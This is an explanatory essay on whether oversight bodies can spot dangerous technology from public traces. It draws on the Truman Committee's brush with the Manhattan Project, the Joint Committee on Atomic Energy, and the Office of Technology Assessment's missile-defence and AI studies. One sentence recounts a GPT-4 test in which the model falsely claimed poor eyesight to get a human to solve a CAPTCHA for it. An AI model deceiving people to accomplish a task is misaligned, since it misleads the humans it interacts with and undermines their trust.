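# Whether legislatures and advisory bodies can detect dangerous AI developments from public information

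## The oversight bodies and the information they can get

Governments and voters rely on public institutions to warn them when a new technology becomes dangerous. These include parliaments, audit offices, expert committees and, more recently, observatories that gather and publish data. Few of them can see inside the laboratories that develop the technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made their task harder, because a few private companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable systems and largely decide what to tell outsiders. The question of whether public institutions can detect dangerous developments from public information predates AI, and the history of physics, surveillance and genetics offers evidence on it.

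An oversight body is any public body that scrutinises a technology on society's behalf without building it or running its own laboratory tests of it. Parliaments are one example, and by May 2026 those in 68 countries had taken some action on AI, according to *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a register that the Inter-Parliamentary Union updates every month.

### Four kinds of body and their powers

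Legislatures have the strongest formal powers to get information. In March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which collected written submissions, held six public hearings and reported that November. An Australian Senate committee can summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, and the Senate can punish a refusal as contempt. In practice, committees mostly invite witnesses instead of summoning them, and a summons has no force against an executive who lives in California. Parliamentary powers also apply mainly to governments. For example, a draft resolution in Argentina's Congress asks the security ministry to explain the structure and tools of its new AI unit. The ministry would have to answer, but the resolution would not require AI developers to disclose anything.

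An audit office checks how a government spends money and runs its programmes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a statutory right to the records of federal agencies, but it cannot demand a private company's files unless a law or a contract gives it that right. An assessment office studies a technology's likely effects before lawmakers decide, a practice known as technology assessment. Austria's parliament commissioned such a study of AI from the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences and received the report in November 2024. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the report drew attention to the spread of modified malicious code and to fraud that generative AI can tailor to its victims. The institute can ask people for information but cannot compel them to provide it. The best-known office of this type, the US Office of Technology Assessment,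 closed in 1995.

A consultative committee is a panel of experts that advises a government. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a long-standing example. The committee cannot give orders, and its influence depends on how willing officials are to follow its recommendations.

Observatories have even less legal power. An observatory continuously collects and publishes data about a technology, usually from public sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does this with news reports of AI incidents. Argentina's Congress has been considering a bill to create a federal AI observatory since July 2024.

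These bodies, often called non-technical, vary in their technical expertise. A Senate committee consists of politicians with a small secretariat. The GAO has had a dedicated team of scientists and engineers since 2019, the Austrian institute employs researchers, and the vaccine committee's members tend to know more about vaccines than the politicians who act on their advice. Their experts can read a developer's account of a test and judge whether the method looks sound, but they cannot repeat the test because none of these bodies runs a laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests on AI models, so it falls outside the definition, though an oversight body may well learn something from it.

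### The ladder of information

What an oversight body can learn depends on who controls the information. The sources can be ranked in five levels, from the furthest from the laboratory to the closest. At each higher level, fewer people are allowed to see the information.

The lowest level of access is to public signals, meaning anything an outsider can lawfully see without the developer's cooperation, such as publications, spending, buildings, job advertisements, products on sale and traces on the web. For example, in April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of the AI company xAI, which had applied for permits for 15. Investigators call work based only on such material open-source intelligence.

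Oversight bodies can also learn from what companies disclose voluntarily. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" about the model's risks. The card describes a test in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an anti-robot puzzle for it. No law required OpenAI to disclose this.

A disclosure law requires developers to publish information, but only the items it names. Since August 2025, developers who bring a new general-purpose AI model to market in the European Union have had to publish a summary of its training data.

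Compelled evidence is information that an authority orders someone to provide for a particular inquiry. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. Its staff published a report on the answers a year later, so the public learned only what the staff chose to include and could legally disclose.

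The highest level is privileged access, where a developer or government gives only certain people access to unpublished models, records, staff or premises. British and American government institutes had this access in 2024, when they tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

Privileged access to information has drawbacks for an oversight body. People who have it usually accept confidentiality terms, so those who know most are often the least free to warn anyone. A company that gives testers access voluntarily can also withdraw it. People who rely on public evidence, such as photographs, can take it to a newspaper the same day, but they have only fragments of information. Compelled evidence has a different weakness, because a committee must already know enough to ask for the right document, and it usually gets that knowledge from public information.

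### From trace to warning

Four things have to happen before a warning does any good:

1. A trace of the development becomes public.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone interprets it correctly.
4. A warning reaches a body able to act while action still helps.

When a warning fails, the remedy depends on what was missing. If there was no public trace, only a disclosure duty, an order or privileged access could have helped. If there was a public trace but nobody looked, an observatory might have caught it. If people looked but misunderstood what they found, they lacked expertise.

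People can interpret evidence correctly without fully understanding the cause. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, the EU body that supplies environmental information to policymakers, gives the example of John Snow, a London physician. In 1849 Snow published evidence that polluted water spread cholera. The Royal College of Physicians called the idea untenable, and the General Board of Health saw no reason to adopt it. When cholera struck the Golden Square area of London in 1854, Snow found that virtually all of 83 people who had died there within six days had drunk from one pump in Broad Street. The authorities removed the pump's handle on his advice, though the outbreak was already declining. Robert Koch did not announce the cholera microbe until thirty years later, but Snow had already correctly interpreted the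 evidence that the official experts misread.

Detection delay is the time between the first public trace of a development and the first warning that correctly identifies it. Suppose that on 1 March a company advertises for engineers to oversee AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that run its research. On 10 May a trade newsletter mentions the advertisement but mistakes the work for ordinary customer-service automation. On 20 September an analyst in a parliamentary library connects the advertisement with a conference talk and tells a committee that the company has handed its experiments over to AI. The detection delay is 203 days, from 1 March to 20 September. The newsletter's report does not count as a warning because it misidentified the development. Even if the company had been using such agents since November, the delay would still start on 1 March, because the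 company had kept them secret and outsiders could not have known about them earlier.

Detecting a hazard early makes action possible but does not guarantee a good outcome. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported to the government that asbestos dust was made up of sharp, glass-like particles and that breathing it injured workers. The government had the power to act, but it did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then, according to the European Environment Agency, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

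### The Collingridge dilemma

Warnings can also come late without any secrecy or official neglect. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is seldom the case. In the early stages control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", in a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

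Controlling a technology late is difficult partly for political reasons. By then, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed and obstruct control. Factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He argued for decisions that people can correct later, for keeping several technical options open, and for systems of many small units rather than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with these proposals.

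The Collingridge dilemma limits what better access could achieve for oversight bodies. It concerns knowledge that nobody has yet, including the developer, so a right to enter a laboratory cannot supply it. But much of what oversight bodies miss is information that engineers already have and have not published. Disclosure duties, orders and access all help bodies get this information. They should help most in a technology's early years, when outsiders have few products or buildings to look at and the technology is still easy to change.

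### How often warnings prove false

A body that warns early will sometimes be wrong, and a society that acts on every warning will suffer the consequences of some mistakes. The number of such mistakes is surprisingly hard to establish.

The 2001 volume cannot settle the question. Its editors picked fourteen well-known hazards, including asbestos, benzene and ozone-depleting chemicals, whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. All fourteen were what the agency calls false negatives, cases in which people thought something was harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Several contributors had played a part in the events, including Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer and had discovered the hole in it. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms. The representatives pointed to a US publication with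 about 25 examples, but did not take up an invitation to submit the strongest six. Plante (2004), reviewing *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century*, the commercial edition of the volume, observed that it contains no case in which early precaution succeeded, and no clear instance of a cautious country escaping a harm that others suffered.

Hansen and Tickner looked for the missing cases in the 2013 sequel, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Their work built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms. A case counted only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence"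 (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk.

Four of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms, all American: the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a cancer risk, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did little damage, and the 1976 swine flu programme. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, cases whose critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or cases where reducing one risk would have raised another.

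The swine flu case is the most instructive for oversight bodies because it involved both an advisory committee and a legislature. In January 1976, a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. Most participants at the vaccine committee's March meeting favoured inoculating the whole population. One member proposed making the vaccine and stockpiling it until a clearer sign appeared, but the meeting never properly discussed his idea. Congress approved 135 million dollars with little debate. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the CDC suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease among the vaccinated. By mid-December the agency had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that prevailing theories of influenza predicted the virus's return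 and that a real pandemic could have killed millions. Still, a British experiment on six volunteers had already suggested that the virus was mild.

Critics have disputed the figure of four. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) argued that the researchers had counted some risks as real on the basis of assumed exposures, deliberately cautious regulatory estimates or ambiguous statistical associations, and that criteria this loose could make even a nonexistent risk "real". The Scientific Alliance, a Cambridge-based group, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network site that the confidence threshold was a subjective judgement and that campaigns against a harmless product are not counted until a regulator acts. The threshold is demanding. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not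 carcinogenic to humans".

How the cases were chosen matters at least as much. A few books, most of them by writers who thought regulation excessive, supplied the majority of the 88, so the list is a sample of contested claims rather than of warnings in general. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) warned, though not about the agency's work, that broad conclusions from cases selected "by convenience or prominence" invite error. They instead compiled 2,878 risks from the literature and drew 100 at random. Their caution applies to any set of famous cases, including the atomic bomb. It also undermines Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, since the agency selected cases in which warnings had been missed.

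Four in 88 is therefore not the rate at which warnings prove false. It leaves out alarms that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, after which vaccination rates in Britain fell. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that gives a better estimate. Mazur took 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed as controversies, and checked them against later knowledge. Eighteen were valid and thirteen, or roughly four in ten, were false. This is also a small list of well-publicised disputes, but nobody had chosen them for how they turned out.

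Mazur also found that the origin of a warning helped predict whether it was true, while the amount of hype did not. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved right more often than those that began with a government agent or a citizens' group. Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen, is the obvious exception. An oversight body that raises an alarm from public signals alone falls into the less reliable group, so it has more reason to have a working scientist check its reading before it goes public.

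## The Truman Committee and the atomic bomb project, 1941–1945

In June 1943 the Truman Committee, which audited war spending for the US Senate, came upon the atomic bomb project and did not recognise it. The Manhattan Project, which the Army had run since 1942 under General Leslie Groves, was building factories in Tennessee and Washington State to make the material for the bomb. The committee's staff noticed the Washington plant and asked about it, but the War Department never told them what it was for.

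Harry Truman, a Democratic senator from Missouri, heard of waste at a new Army base in his home state. He drove about 10,000 miles to look at military sites, then proposed a committee to track how the money was spent. The Senate set it up in March 1941 with Truman as chairman. Senate Resolution 71 authorised it to issue subpoenas, a power that congressional committees did not then have automatically. It seldom needed to use this power. According to a witness named Tolan in the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*, officials came when Congress called them because refusing risked a subpoena and bad publicity.

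The committee was small. It started with 15,000 dollars, of which 9,000 went to its chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, and by June 1941 it had ten investigators and ten administrative assistants. Later that year the Senate raised the budget to 50,000 dollars and the investigative staff grew by half. To find waste, delay and profiteering, they sorted through letters from workers and other informants, sent someone to check the worst complaints, and passed serious cases to a senator. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, predicted that the committee would hold up war production. His deputy, Robert Patterson, urged President Roosevelt to have it abolished, but Roosevelt praised it.

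### What the investigators noticed

The Hanford Engineer Works, built near the small town of Pasco in Washington State to make plutonium for the bomb, was hard to miss. The Army's purchase of the land forced many people to move, and some of the cases went to court. The contractor, Du Pont, needed housing for thousands of workers. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, rumours spread, local newspapers criticised the project, and the Army engineer in charge of the site visited service clubs in nearby towns to try to calm people. Observatories now use the same kinds of traces to track AI data centres.

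The Army hid the meaning of these traces much better. It split up plant blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole from one part, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Security officers also checked contractors' stock registration statements for revealing details. An investigator could see that the plant was enormous, but its purchases gave little clue to what it would produce.

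Accounts differ on what drew the committee's attention. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says it was land purchases. The Atomic Heritage Foundation points to millions of dollars under the vague budget heading "Expediting Production", but cites no source. Truman gave a third explanation when Stimson telephoned him on 17 June 1943, and it deserves the most weight because he gave it at the time. In the transcript, which the blog post *Truman: You don't need to tell me anything else* (2005) copies from Michael Stoff's documentary history of the project, Truman describes a plant in Minneapolis that had been built for a similar purpose and never used. The committee had heard that someone was moving the plant's machinery to Pasco and could not understand why.

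Stimson claimed, with exaggeration, that he was one of two or three men in the world who knew about Pasco, and said it was part of a very important secret development. Truman stopped him, saying "you won't have to say another word to me". Stimson added that the plant had a "unique purpose" but disclosed nothing else about it before the call ended. The Department of Energy's account includes a condition that Stimson take full responsibility for the project.

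Truman had good reasons to drop the inquiry. The country was at war, he trusted Stimson, and his committee had asked only about waste. Nobody had asked whether the project itself was dangerous. The committee suspected the Army of stripping one plant to equip its twin, and Stimson's word was enough to settle whether that transfer made sense.

Truman learned more than the official accounts suggest. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former senator who had become a federal judge in Washington State, that he had been told the land was for a plant to make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. The Department of Energy's statement that Truman did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died is therefore too strong. Within a month of the call he had heard a fairly accurate rumour of its purpose, though he had no idea of the physics or of how far this explosion would differ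 from others.

In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist announced that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's military draft as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the project's site at Oak Ridge, was doing secret work on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread far. In March 1944 Truman tried again, and Stimson again turned him away. Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) records that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco but the War Department would not allow it. Stimson complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance and not to be trusted.

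### The members of Congress who were let in

Groves wanted each person to know only what his job required, and he applied this rule to members of Congress too. That worked while the project could run on money that Congress had already appropriated for the Army Corps of Engineers. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least 600 million dollars for the next fiscal year, so Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the congressional leaders of both parties.

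On 18 February 1944 Stimson briefed Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, in Rayburn's office. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, joined him. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described its place in the war. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, but not for Truman.

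The seven men agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose, to head off discussion and to say nothing, and they kept to this. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter, describes in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* how $800 million went through under "Expediting Production". She searched the record of the floor debates and found nobody who questioned it. One of the senators was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission, the splitting of atoms on which the bomb relied. Everything these men knew about the project came from the officials who wanted the money, and they could not ask anyone else for a second opinion.

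Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. He liked to inspect military sites in person, at his own expense according to Thomas, and he became suspicious of Oak Ridge because nobody would let him in. By February 1945 the project had about 120,000 workers and had spent $1.2 billion. Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Members had heard about the project from constituents, and the Army's trouble finding enough workers had added to the talk.

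On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Engel said it was his duty to find out what the money was for, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. The conversation then turned to land, housing and roads, and Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". The offer was clever because someone could spend weeks looking for waste in those figures without learning anything about the bomb.

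Engel agreed not to oppose the funds on the House floor in return for a promised visit. In May 1945 he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge, with Groves as their guide, and came back convinced that the money had been well spent. No senators inspected the plants until after Japan surrendered.

Truman became President when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Stimson mentioned the project to him soon afterwards. On 24 April Stimson wrote to ask for a talk about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945), and the next day he and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that it lasted 45 minutes at most, although Groves had brought a 23-page report, and that Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. Groves was relieved that Truman, who had investigated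 war spending as a senator, showed no concern about the cost. Stimson warned in his own memorandum that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation if nobody controlled it. The briefing took place 22 months after Truman first asked about Pasco and 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed the secret before the plant at Pasco existed. In 1940 he and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and they announced it in a short note in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to look for the replies he expected from the leading laboratories. He found none, and saw that the best-known fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the work had become secret because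 the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994).

He was right about the secrecy. Refugee physicists in the United States had proposed withholding fission papers in 1939, but their American colleagues at first refused. Opinion changed after war broke out in Europe, and a committee that the National Research Council set up in April 1940 persuaded most of them to withhold sensitive results.

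The senators had far more to look at than Flyorov did, including land, machinery, labour and a great deal of money. But in 1943 the Army might have built a huge closed site to make explosives, poison gas or almost anything else for the war, so seeing one did little to show what it was for. Flyorov knew how many papers a healthy field produces and who ought to be writing them. He also knew that each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and that such a chain reaction might make an enormously powerful explosive. Few explanations other than a weapon would account for so many rivals falling silent on that subject at once.

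His inference could have been wrong, because many physicists had moved to radar and the silence began as a precaution against Germany, when the Americans had very little of a bomb programme to hide. His letter also did not launch the Soviet project by itself, since Soviet spies had already sent Moscow reports on British work. But he read the public evidence correctly, roughly two years after the papers began to disappear and two months before the Army set up the Manhattan District, which built the plants.

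The Truman Committee completed two of the four steps from trace to warning. The traces were public and its staff noticed them, but the staff failed to interpret them, and no warning followed. A physicist on the staff might have made a difference, particularly after 28 June 1943, eleven days after Stimson's call. That day, the Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention the military use of atomic fission, heavy water or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Anyone who had read the pre-war journals could have guessed the weapon from that request. The censors advised the Army to let newspapers near Hanford and Oak Ridge carry some local stories, because a complete blackout would have looked more suspicious.

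Legal access was a smaller obstacle. The committee could have subpoenaed the Pasco records but chose not to. Roosevelt might well have blocked a subpoena, but Truman gave up the inquiry without testing this.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

There was a serious case for keeping Congress out in 1943. The Army wanted to use the bomb by surprise, and even in early 1944 Allied intelligence suggested that Germany might be well advanced towards its own. With hundreds of members, Congress was likely to leak. Rayburn once caught one of the seven briefed men telling a reporter about the money, and had to appeal to the reporter's patriotism to stop the story. Truman's letter to Schwellenbach also supports the Army's case, because he wrote to the judge about the project within a month of promising Stimson to drop the subject.

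Project officials believed in 1944 that their secrecy had prevented any substantial loss of information, but Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were mistaken. The project had more than 1,500 leaks. Soviet agents had sources in its laboratories at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos, and when Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it. The Army found no Axis spying on the project. Its secrecy rules may have helped prevent it, though Germany may not have been looking.

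Hiding the bomb from the full Congress was defensible, and publishing an audit of Hanford in 1943 would have been reckless. The refusal to let in even one or two cleared senators is much harder to defend. The War Department briefed seven legislators in 1944 and kept the secret, but it did so when it needed money, and it asked them only for their votes and their silence. The questions in Stimson's memorandum, about what the bomb would do to the world and who should control it, therefore reached no legislator who was free to work on them before Hiroshima. Those questions had little to do with bomb design, and a few members could have begun work on them a year earlier without revealing anything to Germany.

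### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress secured much closer oversight of atomic energy. A Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy under Brien McMahon of Connecticut opened hearings in November 1945, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". No other oversight body in this history had better access to privileged information. The committee had its own staff, routinely saw secret material, and could write legislation, which joint committees normally cannot do.

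Critics came to see the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as the industry's promoter. McMahon pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Committee members pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop power reactors faster, and two of them, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, sponsored the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Several influential members came from states with large atomic plants or laboratories, such as Washington, New Mexico and Tennessee. Much of the committee's work took place behind closed doors, so other members of Congress had to take its word, much as they had once taken Rayburn's. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged it probably the most powerful committee Congress had ever had, and argued that it had taken on much of the executive's role in making atomic policy.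 Because the committee helped to make that policy, it was badly placed to warn people about it.

Defenders of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy can point to two dangers that only insiders, unlike Truman's investigators, could have found. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit was safe, but the Commission approved construction without publishing their report. Anderson publicly fought the decision, and the committee then used the same 1957 act that protected the industry to require that the advisers' reports on reactors be made public. In 1960 members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear warheads under alarmingly weak control, in some places with little more than a lone American sentry between the weapon and a foreign crew. Their report to President Kennedy helped bring about the electronic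 locks that now prevent anyone from arming such weapons without a code.

Full access made the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy good at catching particular hazards, but years of working alongside the Atomic Energy Commission left it reluctant to ask whether the country was building reactors too fast. By the 1970s many in Congress thought its attachment to nuclear power outweighed its usefulness, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among several ordinary committees.

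## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

The Joint Committee gave Congress a close view of atomic energy. On other technologies, lawmakers still depended on information from the people seeking funding, as the seven men briefed in 1944 had. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get independent advice. The office opened in 1974 and closed in September 1995. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

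### Powers and resources

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 instructed the office to provide "early indications" of a technology's probable benefits and harms. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policy and appointed its director, who sat on the Board without a vote. The Act barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities.

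The Board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The Act did not confine this power to government, so in principle the Board could have demanded a private company's records. The Congressional Research Service describes the power but mentions no use of it, so the Board does not appear to have done so. Federal agencies had to give the office information on request, but companies had no such duty, and the office depended on their goodwill.

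Congress gave the office $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. From fiscal 1985, Congress capped the permanent staff at 143. Temporary recruits brought the total to about 200, and more than half of the professionals had doctorates, according to the office's own account in *Technology Assessment*.

### How the office made a report

The Act allowed a committee chair to request a study alone, but LegBranch's *How Did the Reports of OTA, the Congressional Research Service* (2016) describes a stricter practice in which either the chair and the senior minority-party member made the request together, or a member of the Board made it. This made it harder for one party to order a report against the other.

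A project director then assembled a small team and an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties. The office wanted panelists who disagreed, and its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* explains that it never asked a panel to reach a consensus. Contractors did much of the technical groundwork, and the staff ran workshops, wrote drafts and sent them to outside reviewers. After the director approved the text, it went to the Board before release. Nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in this work each year.

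The finished reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option but did not recommend any. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University later argued that this suited members of Congress, many of whom did not want to be told what to do. It also meant that a hurried reader could finish a report without getting a clear warning.

Several participants at a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University estimated that the office took 18 months or more to produce a study. Its first big study of missile defence took a year and a half, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. The staff tried to make up for the wait by providing briefings, testimony and short memoranda while the work went on.

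### The missile defence study of 1988

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which aimed to find a way to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. In April 1984 the office published a very critical background paper on missile defence by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. The Defense Department formally asked the office to withdraw the paper because of "numerous errors", as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recounted in *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (1984). The office's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him to let it stand, but Heritage complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

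In December 1985 Congress ordered a fuller study, in classified and public versions, and told the office to examine whether anyone could write the software. The advisory panel included both David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI panel earlier that year because he thought the software could never be trusted, and executives of the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer.

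In *SDI* (1988) the office concluded that the proposed missile defence had a significant probability of "suffer[ing] a catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, the first time it was used in war. The office argued that large programs, such as those behind the long-distance telephone network, become dependable only after long use, in which engineers find and correct the faults. A missile defence would get no such period, because its first real use would presumably be its only one and no peacetime test could reproduce a full Soviet attack. The Soviets would also keep changing their missiles and decoys, so programmers would have to keep changing the code. Software aside, the office thought that even a system built at extraordinary speed might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

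Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, replied that the problems were manageable. They pointed out that the armed forces had put the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defence system into service without testing either as a whole. The comparison is weak because Minuteman did not have to track thousands of objects at once, and the office had already listed Aegis among the systems that differed too much from a full missile defence to serve as a model.

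The office delivered the classified version of the study at the end of August 1987 and then had to agree on a public version with the Defense Department. It made no progress until late November, when the organisation that the study criticised began to help. By the end of March 1988 the staffs of the office and that organisation had revised the whole text into a form that both considered unclassified. The department still withheld the last three chapters, on how an enemy might evade or attack the system. The office printed those chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions, and protested in the preface that the decision "stifles rational public debate".

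The Washington Post obtained a summary in April, and the Pentagon responded that some of the most damaging criticisms were based on old information. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Catastrophic Failure* (1988) accused the Pentagon of withholding the report for nearly a year, but by the office's own dates the dispute over clearance lasted seven months. The report came out in June (*The World*, Los Angeles Times, 1988), two and a half years after Congress ordered it.

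The software forecast was never tested because the United States never built the system. It gave up the plan for a large defence in space after the Soviet Union collapsed, and none of the weapons that the office had thought conceivable for the late 1990s went into orbit. Ten years after the study, an independent panel reviewed the smaller missile defences that had grown out of the programme. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program* that the panel had found poor planning and too little testing, and had warned of a "rush to failure". These findings fit the office's worry about testing but do little to prove its claim about software. Annual spending on missile defence was still nearly 4 billion dollars, compared with about 4 billion in 1988.

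The software argument relied little on secret documents. It was based on the past behavior of well-known large programs, and Parnas had publicly made much the same argument in 1985. Privileged access probably helped more with the chapters on how the system could be attacked, which the Pentagon suppressed.

### The 1985 chapter on artificial intelligence

AI was a small field when the office studied it. Its staff held a workshop with leading researchers in October 1983 and published the results in 1985 as part of a report on information technology. In the third chapter, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, they cautioned that people often exaggerated what AI could do. The field had already gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment, and the staff feared that expensive failures in industry and the military would cast doubt on the whole field.

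Much of the excitement concerned expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying "if-then" rules collected in long interviews. Two market research firms expected sales of AI products to grow from about $70 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. The office published these forecasts and listed reasons to doubt them. Expert systems could use fewer than 2,000 rules, had no common sense, and were useless even in fields closely related to their own. Most were also slower than a competent human.

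The office was just as wary of government programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned to spend 600 million dollars over five years on a programme called Strategic Computing. It wanted self-driving vehicles, assistants for combat pilots and systems to help commanders manage a battle. The staff pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings had been mainly engineering problems, while this programme needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. They also thought that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, was unlikely to meet all its goals.

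These judgements held up well. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main aims. DARPA spent just over a billion dollars on Strategic Computing, which most people consider a failure, according to *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of a history of the programme. The self-driving vehicle failed largely because making a computer interpret camera images was much harder than expected. A speaker at the 1983 workshop had singled out this project as far beyond the primitive state of the research.

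However, the chapter does not mention neural networks, the technique behind almost all of today's leading AI systems, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. The physicist John Hopfield had published an influential paper on such networks in 1982, so some of the research was already public, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train them. Nobody could reasonably have predicted in 1983 that neural networks would become the leading technique, because computers were far too slow to show what they could do. The staff did see that cheap memory and chips doing many calculations in parallel would remove some of the field's limits, and these advances were a large part of what eventually made neural networks work. They mentioned only in passing the replacement of skilled workers and the risk of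 relying on automated systems that might fail.

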